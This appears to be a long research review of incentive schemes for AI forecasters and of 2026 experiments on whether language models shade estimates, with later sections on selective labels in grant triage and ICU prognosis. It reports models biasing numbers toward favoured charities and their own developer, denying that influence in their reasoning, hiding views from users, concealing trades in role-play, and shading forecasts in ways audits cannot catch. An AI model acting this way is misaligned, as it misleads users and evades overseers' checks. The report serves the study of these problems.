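Hudson's zero-sum rule needs neither random choice nor a utility function. It pays each forecaster its ordinary accuracy score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters, the formula is

forecaster 1's payment = s(forecaster 1's report) − s(forecaster 2's report),

where s is a symmetric proper score for the option that the decision maker takes. If a choice makes the outcome easier to predict, both scores rise equally and the difference stays the same.

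In Othman and Sandholm's example, option 1 has a 50% chance of success and option 2 has 25%. Suppose two forecasters know this, and the decision maker uses the higher of their two forecasts for each option. If both report 20% for option 1 and an honest 25% for option 2, the decision maker takes option 2 and both receive zero. Either forecaster could do better by reporting the honest 50% for option 1. The decision maker would then take option 1, and the honest forecaster would beat its rival by 0.22 on average under the logarithmic score. A forecaster also loses by overstating. If it reports 60% for option 2 and gets that option chosen, an honest rival beats it by about 0.25 on average.

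Hudson proved that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can do better by changing only its own reports, the decision maker takes its best option and gets honest forecasts for it. Forecasts for the other options may still be somewhat wrong. Hudson also proved that no other symmetric score achieves this, whatever the decision rule. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

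With two forecasters, a decision maker that doesn't want to ignore the lower forecast for each option can average the two instead, as long as its preferences are consistent in a standard sense. Averaging can fail with three. Suppose the battery project has a 95% chance of success and desalination 90%, but all three forecasters report 0% for the battery project and 90% for desalination. If one of them switches to 100% for the battery project and 0% for desalination, the averages become 33% and 60%. None of them can gain by changing its report, so the foundation keeps funding desalination. The foundation can solve this by picking one forecaster at random and following its advice. An honest forecaster would then have a one-in-three chance of getting the battery project funded and beating the others.

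Zero-sum scoring also makes limited random choice more useful. If the foundation wants honest forecasts for some of the projects it usually rejects, it can choose at random among only those it would be willing to fund. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, it would have to risk choosing a disastrous option.

The proofs assume that all forecasters have the same information, and without this assumption the incentive to mislead can return. Suppose developer A has a 70% chance of finishing on time and developer B has 80%. A rival forecaster is right about B but thinks A has only a 30% chance. A better-informed forecaster can report 81% for A and get A hired. Its report is slightly wrong but much closer to the truth than its rival's, so it wins by about 0.30 on average. If it had reported 70%, the manager would have hired B and both forecasters would have received zero. A trader in a decision market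 has the same incentive to get the most mispriced option chosen.

Hudson tested the rule in the simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where ordinary training had taught neural networks to steer. In one version, each network competed against an exact copy of itself. In another, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to get two different forecasts from it. In both versions, the networks became more accurate throughout training, and the simulated decision maker's results kept improving after the results under ordinary training had levelled off.

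A copy makes the same forecast as the network, so the reward in the first version is always zero. The network can still learn because training treats the copy's forecast as fixed when updating the network's own. Changing the decision brings no gain, because the two scores are equal for every action. Training against a copy is therefore almost the same as training that ignores the forecast's effect on the decision, and Hudson found the two similarly effective at removing steering a network had already learned. Using two different forecasts removed it faster and more completely. That result suggests that small random disagreements do little harm, but it doesn't test forecasters with very different information.

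The payments always add up to zero, so the forecasters can't raise their total score by colluding, but they can still collude to get a particular decision. Suppose both forecasters gain 0.02 if desalination wins, and both report that the battery project is slightly worse than desalination when it is really better by x. Under the mayor's version of the quadratic score, either could report honestly and beat the other by 2x², but would lose the 0.02. The agreement therefore holds only if the projects are within 10 percentage points of each other, the same limit as for the mayor's forecaster. Two copies of one AI model might keep the agreement however large the gap, because any reasoning that leads one copy to shade will lead the other to do the same.

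The decision maker also has to describe the options in enough detail. If an option is only "go out for lunch", a forecast can still influence what the person orders. Hudson shows that more detail doesn't have to make the search much longer. Forecasters can compare the two halves of the list, then the two halves of the better half, and so on, so ten comparisons are enough for about 1,000 options.

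### Forecasts that change the outcome

When a published forecast changes the outcome directly, a forecaster who wants a high score gains by making the event more predictable. Boeken and colleagues remove this gain by scoring only the forecast's error, meaning its distance from the event's actual probability once the forecast is published. Someone who sees the results of many similar cases can estimate this error separately from the event's unpredictability. Under the quadratic score, the estimate is the squared difference between the forecast and the share of those cases in which the event happened, minus a small correction for chance variation in that share.

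In the earlier example of a published forecast that attracts engineers to a battery project, the forecaster did best by reporting 90%, which raised the actual chance from 80% to 82%. Under the new rule, that report is off by 8 percentage points and has an expected penalty of 0.0064, while the honest 80% has none. The method needs at least two observed results for each option, so it suits a hospital with many patients better than a foundation making a single grant. It also leaves the forecaster free to choose between several honest forecasts, such as the 10%, 60% and 90% chances of a bank run. It can't penalise a false forecast for an option that nobody tries, so a forecaster with any outside interest can still get a rival option rejected by understating its chances.

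An audit can examine what a forecaster knew, so in principle it can cover forecasts for rejected options. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies a forecaster that is fined if an audit shows it misreported, where larger misreports are more likely to be caught. Adding such fines to an ordinary score reduces exaggeration but never eliminates it, because the expected penalty for a very small misreport is still close to zero. In the battery example, a fine that is on average as steep as the score's own penalty lowers the best report from 90% to about 84%, and a fine five times as steep lowers it to about 81%.

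Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed fee and relying only on the audit. The forecaster then gains nothing from a more predictable outcome and does best by avoiding the fine. But the auditor must be able to tell what the right forecast was, and Chan says it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. Chan also defines the right forecast as the probability before publication, which can mislead readers when the forecast changes people's behaviour. In one of Chan's models, a confident forecast makes an election closer because some of the favourite's supporters stay at home. An audited forecaster would report the original 80%, but the actual chance would then fall to about 69%.

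Armstrong and O'Rourke propose scoring a forecast only when nobody reads it. They call this design a counterfactual oracle, where an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. On a small, random share of occasions, a program hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the forecast. On all other occasions, the system receives zero and shuts down before anyone sees the answer. Because an unread answer can't influence events, the system does best under a proper score by reporting what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

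They tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When nobody saw the forecasts, profits ranged from 0 to 25. When a forecast was published, the company's profit became 70% of the original figure plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For a company that would have earned 10 without publication, it predicted 10, and the company earned 13. The only forecast that would have been right after publication was 17.5.

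The method in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* therefore protects against manipulation, but its forecasts can be wrong once people read them. This isn't a drawback for warnings, because people ask about future dangers in order to prevent them, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out. That paper also describes a version in which the hidden answers occur only in the system's model of the world, so users never have to discard a real answer.

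In the original design, the system learns only from the answers that nobody reads. If the program hides 1% of them, a hundred questions provide one useful result on average. *Problems with counterfactual oracles* discusses this problem. Users must also be able to check the result without having seen the forecast. If they ask whether a treatment works, they must test it when the program hides the answer. If the foundation asks which of two projects to choose, it would have to decide without advice on those occasions, for example by tossing a coin.

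A reply in *Oracle paper* confirms that the design assumes the system cares only about its reward for the current question. A system that also cared about later questions might use a published answer to make them easier. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* treats caring only about the current question as a separate property, so hiding answers does not create it.

A forecaster with a stake in the outcome can be more dangerous under this design than under an ordinary score, because it can influence decisions only when people read its answer, and accuracy isn't rewarded then. Suppose the mayor hides 1% of the rain forecasts, and the forecaster gains 0.02 from a hall booking. Misreporting by x now lowers its score by only 0.01 × 2x² on average, so the forecaster would be willing to misreport by almost any amount. The mayor could multiply the score by 100 to limit misreporting to about 10 percentage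 points again.

### Choosing which outcomes to ask about

A forecaster can mislead a decision maker by choosing which outcomes to list, even if every stated probability is correct. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a manager deciding whether to replace an old software system.

| Outcome | Value to the manager | Chance with old software | Chance with new software |
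|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

If the forecaster reports the chances of all four outcomes, the manager calculates an expected value of 7.6 for the old software and 7.45 for the new, and keeps the old. Suppose the forecaster instead reports only the chance of reaching the target, correctly giving 70% for the old software and 75% for the new. The manager then assumes that major and minor failures are equally likely, and values the old software at 7.4 and the new at 7.75. The manager installs the new software without learning that it is four times as likely as the old to have a major failure.

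Listing every possible outcome would avoid this, but the list could be too long to read. Hudson and colleagues proved that no payment to a single forecaster can guarantee the shortest sufficient list for every decision maker. Sometimes a very short list is enough, so the payment must reward short lists. But the forecaster can then collect the reward for a short list that leaves out something important, and the decision maker can't tell that anything is missing.

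The proposed remedy uses two forecasters. The first proposes a list of outcomes, and the second may split any of them into more specific ones. Both have an incentive to keep the list short, but if the extra detail changes the decision, the first forecaster pays a large penalty to the second. In equilibrium, the first forecaster gives the shortest list for which no further detail would change the decision. In the software example, it could combine the two successful outcomes but would have to list minor and major failures separately.

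Another version lets the first forecaster answer with still finer detail that changes the decision back. This produces the shortest list that leads to the right decision, which may give the manager very little information. In the software example, a manager with no information would keep the old software, which happens to be right, so the forecaster wouldn't need to list any separate outcomes.

These results assume that both forecasters have the same beliefs and care only about their rewards. The penalty still helps against outside interests, because it stays the same size even when the decision is close. A forecaster will expose an omission if the reward is worth more to it than the decision it would otherwise get.

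Hudson and colleagues tried the second-opinion rule on images of handwritten digits. A neural network learned to reveal just enough of an image for another network to recognise the digit. It needed an average of 35 of the 784 pixels, and the other network was right more than 98.5% of the time.

They also asked Claude Opus 5 to choose tests that would help a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, decide which of two programs was better. Sonnet saw the test results but not the programs. When the experimenters simply asked for tests, Opus provided nearly 14 on average. Insisting on brevity brought the average below two, but Sonnet then made worse decisions. Compared with ordinary prompts, prompts that explained the second-opinion or rebuttal rules and told Opus to maximise its score led to better decisions with fewer tests.

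Six of the eight open models trained on the second-opinion rewards learned to use fewer tests, and accuracy fell significantly in only one. These experiments show that the rules can make helpful models more concise. None of the models had a reason to hide anything, so the experiments don't show whether a second opinion would expose a forecaster that had one.

### Which remedies work for which forecasters

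| Remedy | Score-seeking forecaster | Outcome-interested forecaster | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, with each score divided by the option's chance | Works | Can change only close decisions | Sometimes taking a worse option |
| Shares in the decision maker's utility | Works | Works if its share of the harm exceeds its private benefit | Measuring everything the decision maker values |
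| Zero-sum scores | Works | Can change only close decisions, unless the forecasters coordinate | Forecasters with the same information |
| Scoring only the forecast's error | Removes the gain from steering | Fails, because talking down a rejected option is still free | Many similar cases |
| Fixed pay with audits | Works | Can change only close decisions if fines are large | An auditor who knows the right forecast |
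| Scoring only unread forecasts | Works if it cares only about the current question | Can make shading cheaper | Accepting forecasts that may be wrong once people read them |
| Second opinion on the list of outcomes | Works | Works if exposing an omission pays more than the private benefit | Forecasters with the same beliefs |

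## Do today's AI systems shade the estimates they give?

The remedy an AI forecaster needs depends on whether its reports are influenced by its score, by the outcome of the decision, or by neither. Experiments published in 2026 show that language models move some estimates towards results they favour, and that they will state an inflated number when a prompt gives them a reason to. No experiment has yet shown a model reporting a probability that differs from its own measured estimate in order to get an outcome it had not been told to seek.

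### How good AI forecasters are, and who uses them

On ordinary forecasting questions, AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people. Metaculus regularly compares professional forecasters with AI programs, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question that summer, a margin that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. People still took the top four individual places in the summer contest. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest that August.

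The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July. On this benchmark, the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them, a method that Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises. Dominus (2026) adds that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on some questions, and that none of the 527 forecasters tested on the benchmark by August reliably beat that price.

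Traders are among the early users. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes a start-up founder who says their AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Companies also sell conditional forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The institute is working on a new benchmark.

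Accuracy contests provide little evidence about shading. The outcome of every scored question becomes known, and the forecasts hardly affect it, so a bot has nothing to gain from a false report. The institute is also developing tests of how well AI systems forecast the effects of a choice. The tests use Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can reload and replay with one choice changed. Researchers could also use such a game to detect a forecaster that makes a rival option look worse than it is, because they can go back and try the option that the player rejected.

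### How a model could learn to shade

A model could come to shade its forecasts even if no one instructs it to. Hudson notes that a system that searches for the report with the highest expected score may choose one that steers the decision.

Selection among models can have the same effect even if no model searches for anything. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a simple test for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. A program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best honest prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying in the next round, so it becomes perfectly predictable.

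If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, honest predictions have an average squared error of 1 for each, or 2 in total. A program that always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number has an average squared error of about 1.25 on that number and 0 on the first.

Programs trained in the ordinary way made the honest prediction, because each update compares a prediction with the number that followed it, and a false prediction helps only in the next round. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training without changing the scoring formula. This method trains several programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs that happened to make the false prediction had lower errors, so the method copied them, which could lead to high rates of false prediction.

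Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it exists but training doesn't lead programs to act on it. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive, as it did in their experiments. In a simulated news service, population-based training produced recommenders that changed users' interests sooner, faster and by more than recommenders trained without it. Moving programs between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

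A model may also carry over a habit from training. If human raters prefer encouraging answers, for instance, a model may learn to give high chances of success and keep doing so when an investor asks for a forecast.

The most worrying possibility is that a model acquires preferences about outcomes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and colleagues, discusses using very capable predictive models to plan how to reduce the danger from AI. One risk it lists is that the supposed predictor is really a deceptive agent.

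The main argument against expecting shading is that most training doesn't reward a model for its influence. A language model first learns to predict text that already exists, and a company can train it further on forecasting questions whose answers are already known. Krueger and colleagues agree that a model has no incentive to change the data when they are fixed and independent. This is a good reason to doubt that a model trained only in this way would shade its estimates to improve its score, but a weaker one when the model also learns from people's ratings or from live use. It also doesn't rule out shading that comes from learned preferences, because a model could come to favour good causes, or its own developer, without being rewarded for shading.

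### Telling shading from error

A model shades a forecast when it reports something other than its own estimate because of the effects the report will have. A forecast can also be wrong in a convenient direction just because the model estimated badly, in which case the report is biased but matches the estimate. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes four mistakes researchers can make when they infer deception from a model's answers, and tests them on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

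Asking a model afterwards what it really thought is a mistake. Shkolnikov told the models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked for the choice, the answers were spread across all ten options. The text up to that question was identical in every run, so the models can't have been recalling different earlier choices. When the prompt specified the secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. A forecaster's later account of its "true" estimate could likewise be an invention.

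Language models can also give false answers by chance, because they usually select their words partly at random. Shkolnikov showed the models a log of equipment warnings and asked a yes-or-no question about it. In cases where random selection could produce the false answer, about a fifth of the answers were false, even though the models sometimes assigned a higher probability to the true answer.

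If a model consistently prefers a false answer, researchers still have to show that the preference depends on what the answer achieves. Shkolnikov tested this with a role-play in which a manager asked a trading program whether it had acted on inside information, which it had. Gemma's preference for hiding the fact was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not know than when the manager already knew, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. With negatively worded questions, the differences were only 8 points and 1 point.

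Finally, the strategy may come from the prompt. Giving the models a goal and a reason to hide the trade had much less effect than also telling them to hide it. That instruction increased the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. A developer needs to know where a false report came from to prevent it, though someone relying on the forecast may not care.

A convincing test for shading would therefore measure the model's estimate separately from its report, and change only the consequences of the report. Each experiment below does part of this.

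### Inconsistent estimates with nothing at stake

A model's probabilities can be biased even when they affect nothing. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) gave 16 models 60 short scenarios, such as a student taking an exam, and asked each model for the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%, but their sum averaged 110% for GPT-5.4 and about 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a scenario stated the probability, every model repeated it exactly, so the inconsistency arose only when a model had to make its own estimate.

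Cho and Koshiyama call a model optimistic if the chances it gives for success and failure add up to more than 100%, as they do for 14 of the 16 models. But this total can't measure optimism, because swapping the two chances leaves it unchanged. If a model gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, the total is 85%, which their formula counts as pessimistic. A total above 100% shows that a model gives too much probability to the outcomes it is asked about. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gave average chances of about 57% for success and 56% for failure.

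This could still distort a decision. Suppose the foundation has two equally good projects and asks for one project's chance of success and the other's chance of failure. If the model answers 55% to both questions, the first project seems to have a 55% chance of success and the second only 45%.

Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 models before and after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The total fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen models and rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama models. Developers can evidently change how a model states probabilities without meaning to.

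The test can't detect shading, because the answers have no consequences and the test has no separate measure of the model's estimate. The two answers often contradict each other, so a model may not have a single estimate for its report to differ from.

### When a number decides a donation

The most direct evidence that consequences affect a model's estimates comes from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked models for the most accurate estimate of quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. The threshold was the model's median answer when no bet was mentioned. In other runs, the researchers swapped the causes.

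If the bet had no effect on a model's estimates, they would fall on the side of the threshold that helped the good cause about half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on that side about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 did 58% of the time. Ordinary error can't explain this, because a model that overestimated the number of spots would do so whichever side helped the good cause.

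In one run, the good cause would get the money if Claude Opus 4.6 answered below 40 million. In the summary of its reasoning, the estimate falls from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, and the answer is repeatedly described as honest. Across many runs, Claude Opus 4.7 revised its estimates upwards while reasoning when a high number helped the good cause, and downwards when a low number did.

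The experiment shows that a report's consequences can change what the model reports. It doesn't show whether the model, when it answers, still has an estimate that differs from the number it gives. The model may have adjusted its assumptions until it reached a convenient result, and then treated that result as its estimate. Betley and colleagues conclude that the model either fails to notice the manipulation or notices it and is dishonest; either way, the user gets a misleading number.

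The models' reasoning sometimes shows the influence. Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote that they were adjusting an estimate to help the good cause, whereas Claude models often wrote that they were not influenced. The answers that users see mostly don't mention the adjustment. In most models, longer reasoning was associated with less bias, but this may be because models stop reasoning sooner when their first estimate already favors the good cause.

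Some of the effect may come from trying to please the user. In one variant, the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would choose the charity. Claude models' estimates still favoured the user, though less strongly than they had favoured the good cause. A model may also show a small bias because it has weaker preferences about the donation, not because it keeps its preferences out of its estimates.

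Telling the models that they were in an evaluation reduced the bias on average. Tests may therefore understate the problem if models recognise them.

Betley and colleagues also tested a forecast that someone might really use. A user considering an investment in an AI company asked for the chance that the AI bubble would pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was another company. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

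A model might reasonably take this question to be about the company's own prospects, so the researchers also quoted a sceptical tweet that tagged one company, then asked how likely it was that any company would reach human-level AI using language models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave answers more favourable to Anthropic when the tweet tagged the company.

A model can also influence a decision by selecting which evidence to present, like the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. Betley and colleagues had a user ask Claude models for research on whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one. The models presented the research as more favourable to leaving when the new job was at Anthropic than when the current job was.

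AI systems that grade other systems can have similar biases. The researchers had one model write a set of answers, then labelled them as the work of different models. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gave higher scores to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o. Instructing the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

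### When the prompt supplies both the truth and a motive

If researchers tell a model the right answer, they don't have to measure its estimate. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues did this in *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), with eight models and 39,569 requests. They told each model the true value of a quantity between 0 and 1 and had it send a message to a receiver, who would choose an action. The best action for the receiver equalled the true value, but the prompt gave the model a higher payoff if the action was slightly above it. The city's adviser in the flood-defence example had the same kind of bias.

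In cheap-talk theory, such an adviser can credibly communicate only a range. The models instead stated the true value plus their bias. If the truth was 0.50 and the bias 0.12, a typical report was 0.62. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of this sum. Telling the models to be honest or to maximise their payoff made almost no difference.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues call this exaggeration transparent because a receiver who has learned the size of the bias can subtract it and recover the original value. But the messages were usually just numbers, with no warning that they were biased. A receiver who took 0.62 at face value would be misled into choosing 0.62, the action that gave the model its highest payoff.

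When the researchers told the models how many ranges the theory allowed, the four reasoning models stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did. So some models could be strategically vague, but they did so only when given the hint. Vagueness would have lowered their payoff, because the receiver had learned to correct for their bias.

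This experiment does show models reporting estimates that differ from the true value, which was in their prompt. But the prompt also gave them a motive to do so. The results therefore show how models report when someone assigns them a bias, as a company might with a sales assistant, but not whether models have preferences of their own that would produce the same behaviour.

### Advice that favours the model's own view

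In *Advising or Convincing?* (November 2026), Pradhan, Fore and colleagues looked inside six models for views that didn't appear in their advice. They asked the models about 220 questions with no correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They first forced each model to choose a side. Then, in a new conversation, a user who leaned towards one side asked for help thinking the question through.

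When the user leaned against the model's choice, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user agreed with the model. Only 15% of the critical replies disclosed that the model had a view of its own. This disclosure rate was 42% for Claude Sonnet 5, 9% for GPT-5.6 Terra and zero for Muse Glimmer 30B.

A neutral reply can hide a strong view or reflect the lack of one. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer both avoided a verdict in about 88% of their replies to public policy questions. But when forced to choose, Muse Glimmer took a strong position on 73% of these questions, and Claude Sonnet 5 on only 4%.

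Three of the models have public weights, so the researchers could examine their internal activity. They trained a probe, a simple program that reads this activity, to tell which side a model had chosen. One of the models, Ministral 14B, followed users' political views almost perfectly in its replies, but the probe still identified the model's own side with 88% accuracy, compared with a baseline of 53%.

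Pradhan and colleagues then altered the activity that distinguished agreement from disagreement. This reversed the advice in two of the three models, so the hidden position was affecting what those two models told users. The same change had little effect when a user asked a model to argue for a particular side.

None of this is evidence of a shaded estimate. The questions have no true answer and don't call for a probability, and when a model argues for the side it chose, its answer matches its view, even if the answer doesn't acknowledge one. But researchers could test forecasts in a similar way, by training a probe to read a model's estimate of a project's chance of success, then varying the consequences of a high or low report. If the report changed while the estimate stayed the same, that would be strong evidence of shading. If both changed, the consequences would be biasing the estimate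 itself. For closed models, only the developers could run this test.

### How far such advice moves people

Biased advice does harm only if people act on it, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Pradhan and colleagues cite studies in which advice influenced people who knew it came from a model, and one in which the effect of ordinary conversation could be too small to detect. Another study found that warning people about a sycophantic system changed what they thought of it but didn't reliably reduce its influence.

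A change in opinion is an imperfect guide to how much people rely on a forecast. People often already have opinions about politics or morals, but the foundation's staff may ask for a forecast because they have no idea how likely a new battery is to work. A forecast may also arrive just when someone is about to decide.

An average change in opinion is also a poor guide to how many decisions will change, because whether an error reverses a choice depends on how close the choice was as well as on the size of the error.

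A program that automatically applies the max rule relies completely on the numbers. An AI agent may rely almost as completely on a probability from another model, since all 16 models in Cho and Koshiyama's test repeated stated probabilities exactly. People may instead distrust a forecast or compare it with another source. Researchers could measure reliance directly by giving people different forecasts for the same decision and recording what they choose.

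## What changes when AI forecasts allocate scarce resources?

A foundation choosing between two projects can examine both forecasts closely. If it receives 1,000 applications and can fund 100, it may instead use an AI system to estimate each project's chance of success, then fund the 100 with the highest estimates. Hospitals, banks and safety inspectors can also use rankings when they have more cases than they can handle. Near the cutoff, a small error in an estimate can change who gets a grant or a hospital bed.

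Funders have begun to let AI reject applications. *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that AI had removed half of the applications for some cybersecurity grants before any person read them. The grants were funded by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public body. After a backlash, CRANE, the funder running the call, said it would look at all the applications again (*Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, Times Higher Education, 2026).

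### Outcomes that nobody sees

The foundation learns how the 100 funded projects turn out, but nothing about the other 900. This is called the selective-labels problem, since a recorded outcome is a "label" in machine learning. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes it in bail decisions, where a judge can find out whether a defendant will return for a court hearing only by releasing them. At the child-maltreatment hotline discussed in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), the outcome is known only for cases that staff decide to take up. A bank sees repayments only on the loans it approved, and Fybish and Susnjak note that the bank may train its next model on those loans alone.

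As with the foundation's two projects, nothing refutes an estimate that wrongly gets a candidate rejected. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the data come from the decisions that the new system is supposed to improve (D’Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*).

Differences between decision makers can help estimate what would have happened to people who were turned down. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random. A strict judge releases 60% of them, and 10% of those released miss their hearing. A lenient judge releases 90%, and 20% of those released miss theirs. For every 100 defendants, that is 6 missed hearings under the strict judge and 18 under the lenient one. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, the 30 extra people account for 12 missed hearings, a rate of 40%. *Building Non-Discriminatory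 Algorithms in Selected Data* makes a similar correction using the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City.

Nobody learns anything about the 10% whom even the lenient judge detains. The method also depends on judges disagreeing. If they all followed the same AI forecast, they would release the same people, and there would be no difference to learn from.

### Shading 100 estimates by two points

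Suppose the foundation's cutoff falls at a 50% chance of success. The forecaster's honest estimates for the 100 applications nearest the cutoff are spread evenly from 48% to 52%, so 50 of them would get a grant if it reported honestly. Half of the 100 are battery projects, which the forecaster favours, and half are desalination projects, and both groups have the same spread of estimates. The forecaster raises these battery estimates by 2 points, lowers these desalination estimates by 2 points, and reports the other 900 estimates honestly.

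All 50 battery projects now rank above all 50 desalination projects. With honest estimates, the foundation would have funded 25 of each, so 25 of its 100 grants shift from desalination to battery projects. The number depends on how many applications are close to the cutoff. If the same 100 applications were spread from 46% to 54%, about 12 grants would shift.

The Brier loss is the quadratic score with its sign reversed. A 2-percentage-point misreport raises it by 0.02², or 0.0004, on average. The misreporting affects a tenth of the applications, so the average loss over all 1,000 rises by only 0.00004. Even a perfect forecaster has an expected loss of 0.25 on a project with a 50% chance of success.

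The foundation's results barely change either. The 25 battery projects that gain grants have an average 49% chance of success, compared with 51% for the 25 desalination projects that lose them, so the foundation expects 0.5 fewer successes from its 100 grants. The harm falls on the 25 rejected applicants, and on desalination research if the same thing happens every year.

The foundation sees only 100 outcomes, so it can't calculate the average loss over all applications. Among the 50 funded projects whose forecasts were shaded, it would expect 26 successes, when honest forecasts would lead it to expect 25. Chance alone typically moves the count by 3 or 4. The forecaster could remove even this small discrepancy by leaving the battery estimates unchanged and lowering the desalination estimates by just over 4 points. The same 25 grants would still go to different applicants, and every forecast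 the foundation could check would be honest.

### How many outcomes an audit needs

To measure the bias, the foundation needs outcomes from projects that the ranking did not select, so it has to fund some applications near the cutoff at random. When chances are near 50%, the number of outcomes it needs is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / b² = 1.96 / b²,

where b is the bias. The 1.96 in the brackets limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a bias that is really there. The 0.25 is the variance of an outcome that is equally likely to be a success or a failure. The table's last column assumes that the foundation funds 50 randomly chosen applications in each round of grants.

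| Bias | Random outcomes needed | Rounds of grants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 19,600 | 392 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 98 |
| 5 points | about 780 | 16 |
| 10 points | about 200 | 4 |

A foundation could therefore detect a 10-point bias within a few years, but detecting a 2-point bias would take about a century of annual rounds. The auditor must also know which estimates might be too high and which too low. If the auditor averaged the errors on all 100 shaded applications, the battery and desalination biases would cancel, and no number of outcomes would reveal them.

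### When patients die as forecast

Doctors faced this problem long before AI. Many patients remain in a coma after doctors resuscitate them from a cardiac arrest. If doctors think a patient is very unlikely to recover, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Mertens, King and colleagues (2022) point out in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* that if the forecast was mistaken, nobody can learn from the mistake.

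In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often this happens, using the records of 2,391 comatose patients at one centre. For 1,431 of them, the outcome with full treatment was uncertain. Of these, 867 had died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological forecast, and 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, possibly after their treatment was limited. Thirty-eight experts, working in groups, reviewed the records and estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

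In 63.8% of these cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, and in 15.9% all of them did. At a threshold of 10%, the figures were 14.2% and about 1%. So the experts thought most of these patients had little hope, but they often did not all agree that there was none.

Nobody can check the experts' estimates either. The experts knew that the patients had died, and they had built their expertise in hospitals where doctors often withdraw treatment. Without such judgements, the data are consistent with almost any conclusion. Elmer and colleagues observed good outcomes in 26% of all patients, but the figure would be 86% if everyone in the uncertain group could have recovered.

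Waiting longer before deciding whether to withdraw life-sustaining treatment would reveal some mistakes. The Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours after a severe brain injury, according to the review *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*. In the data from Elmer and colleagues, a quarter of withdrawals for a poor neurological forecast came within 37 hours of cardiac arrest. A quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake.

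AI could make the cycle harder to escape, because developers retrain models on the results. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so none of them gets ECMO, and they die. When the developers retrain the model on these deaths, it predicts a 0% chance. If ECMO improves, the hospital won't find out that these patients could now benefit.

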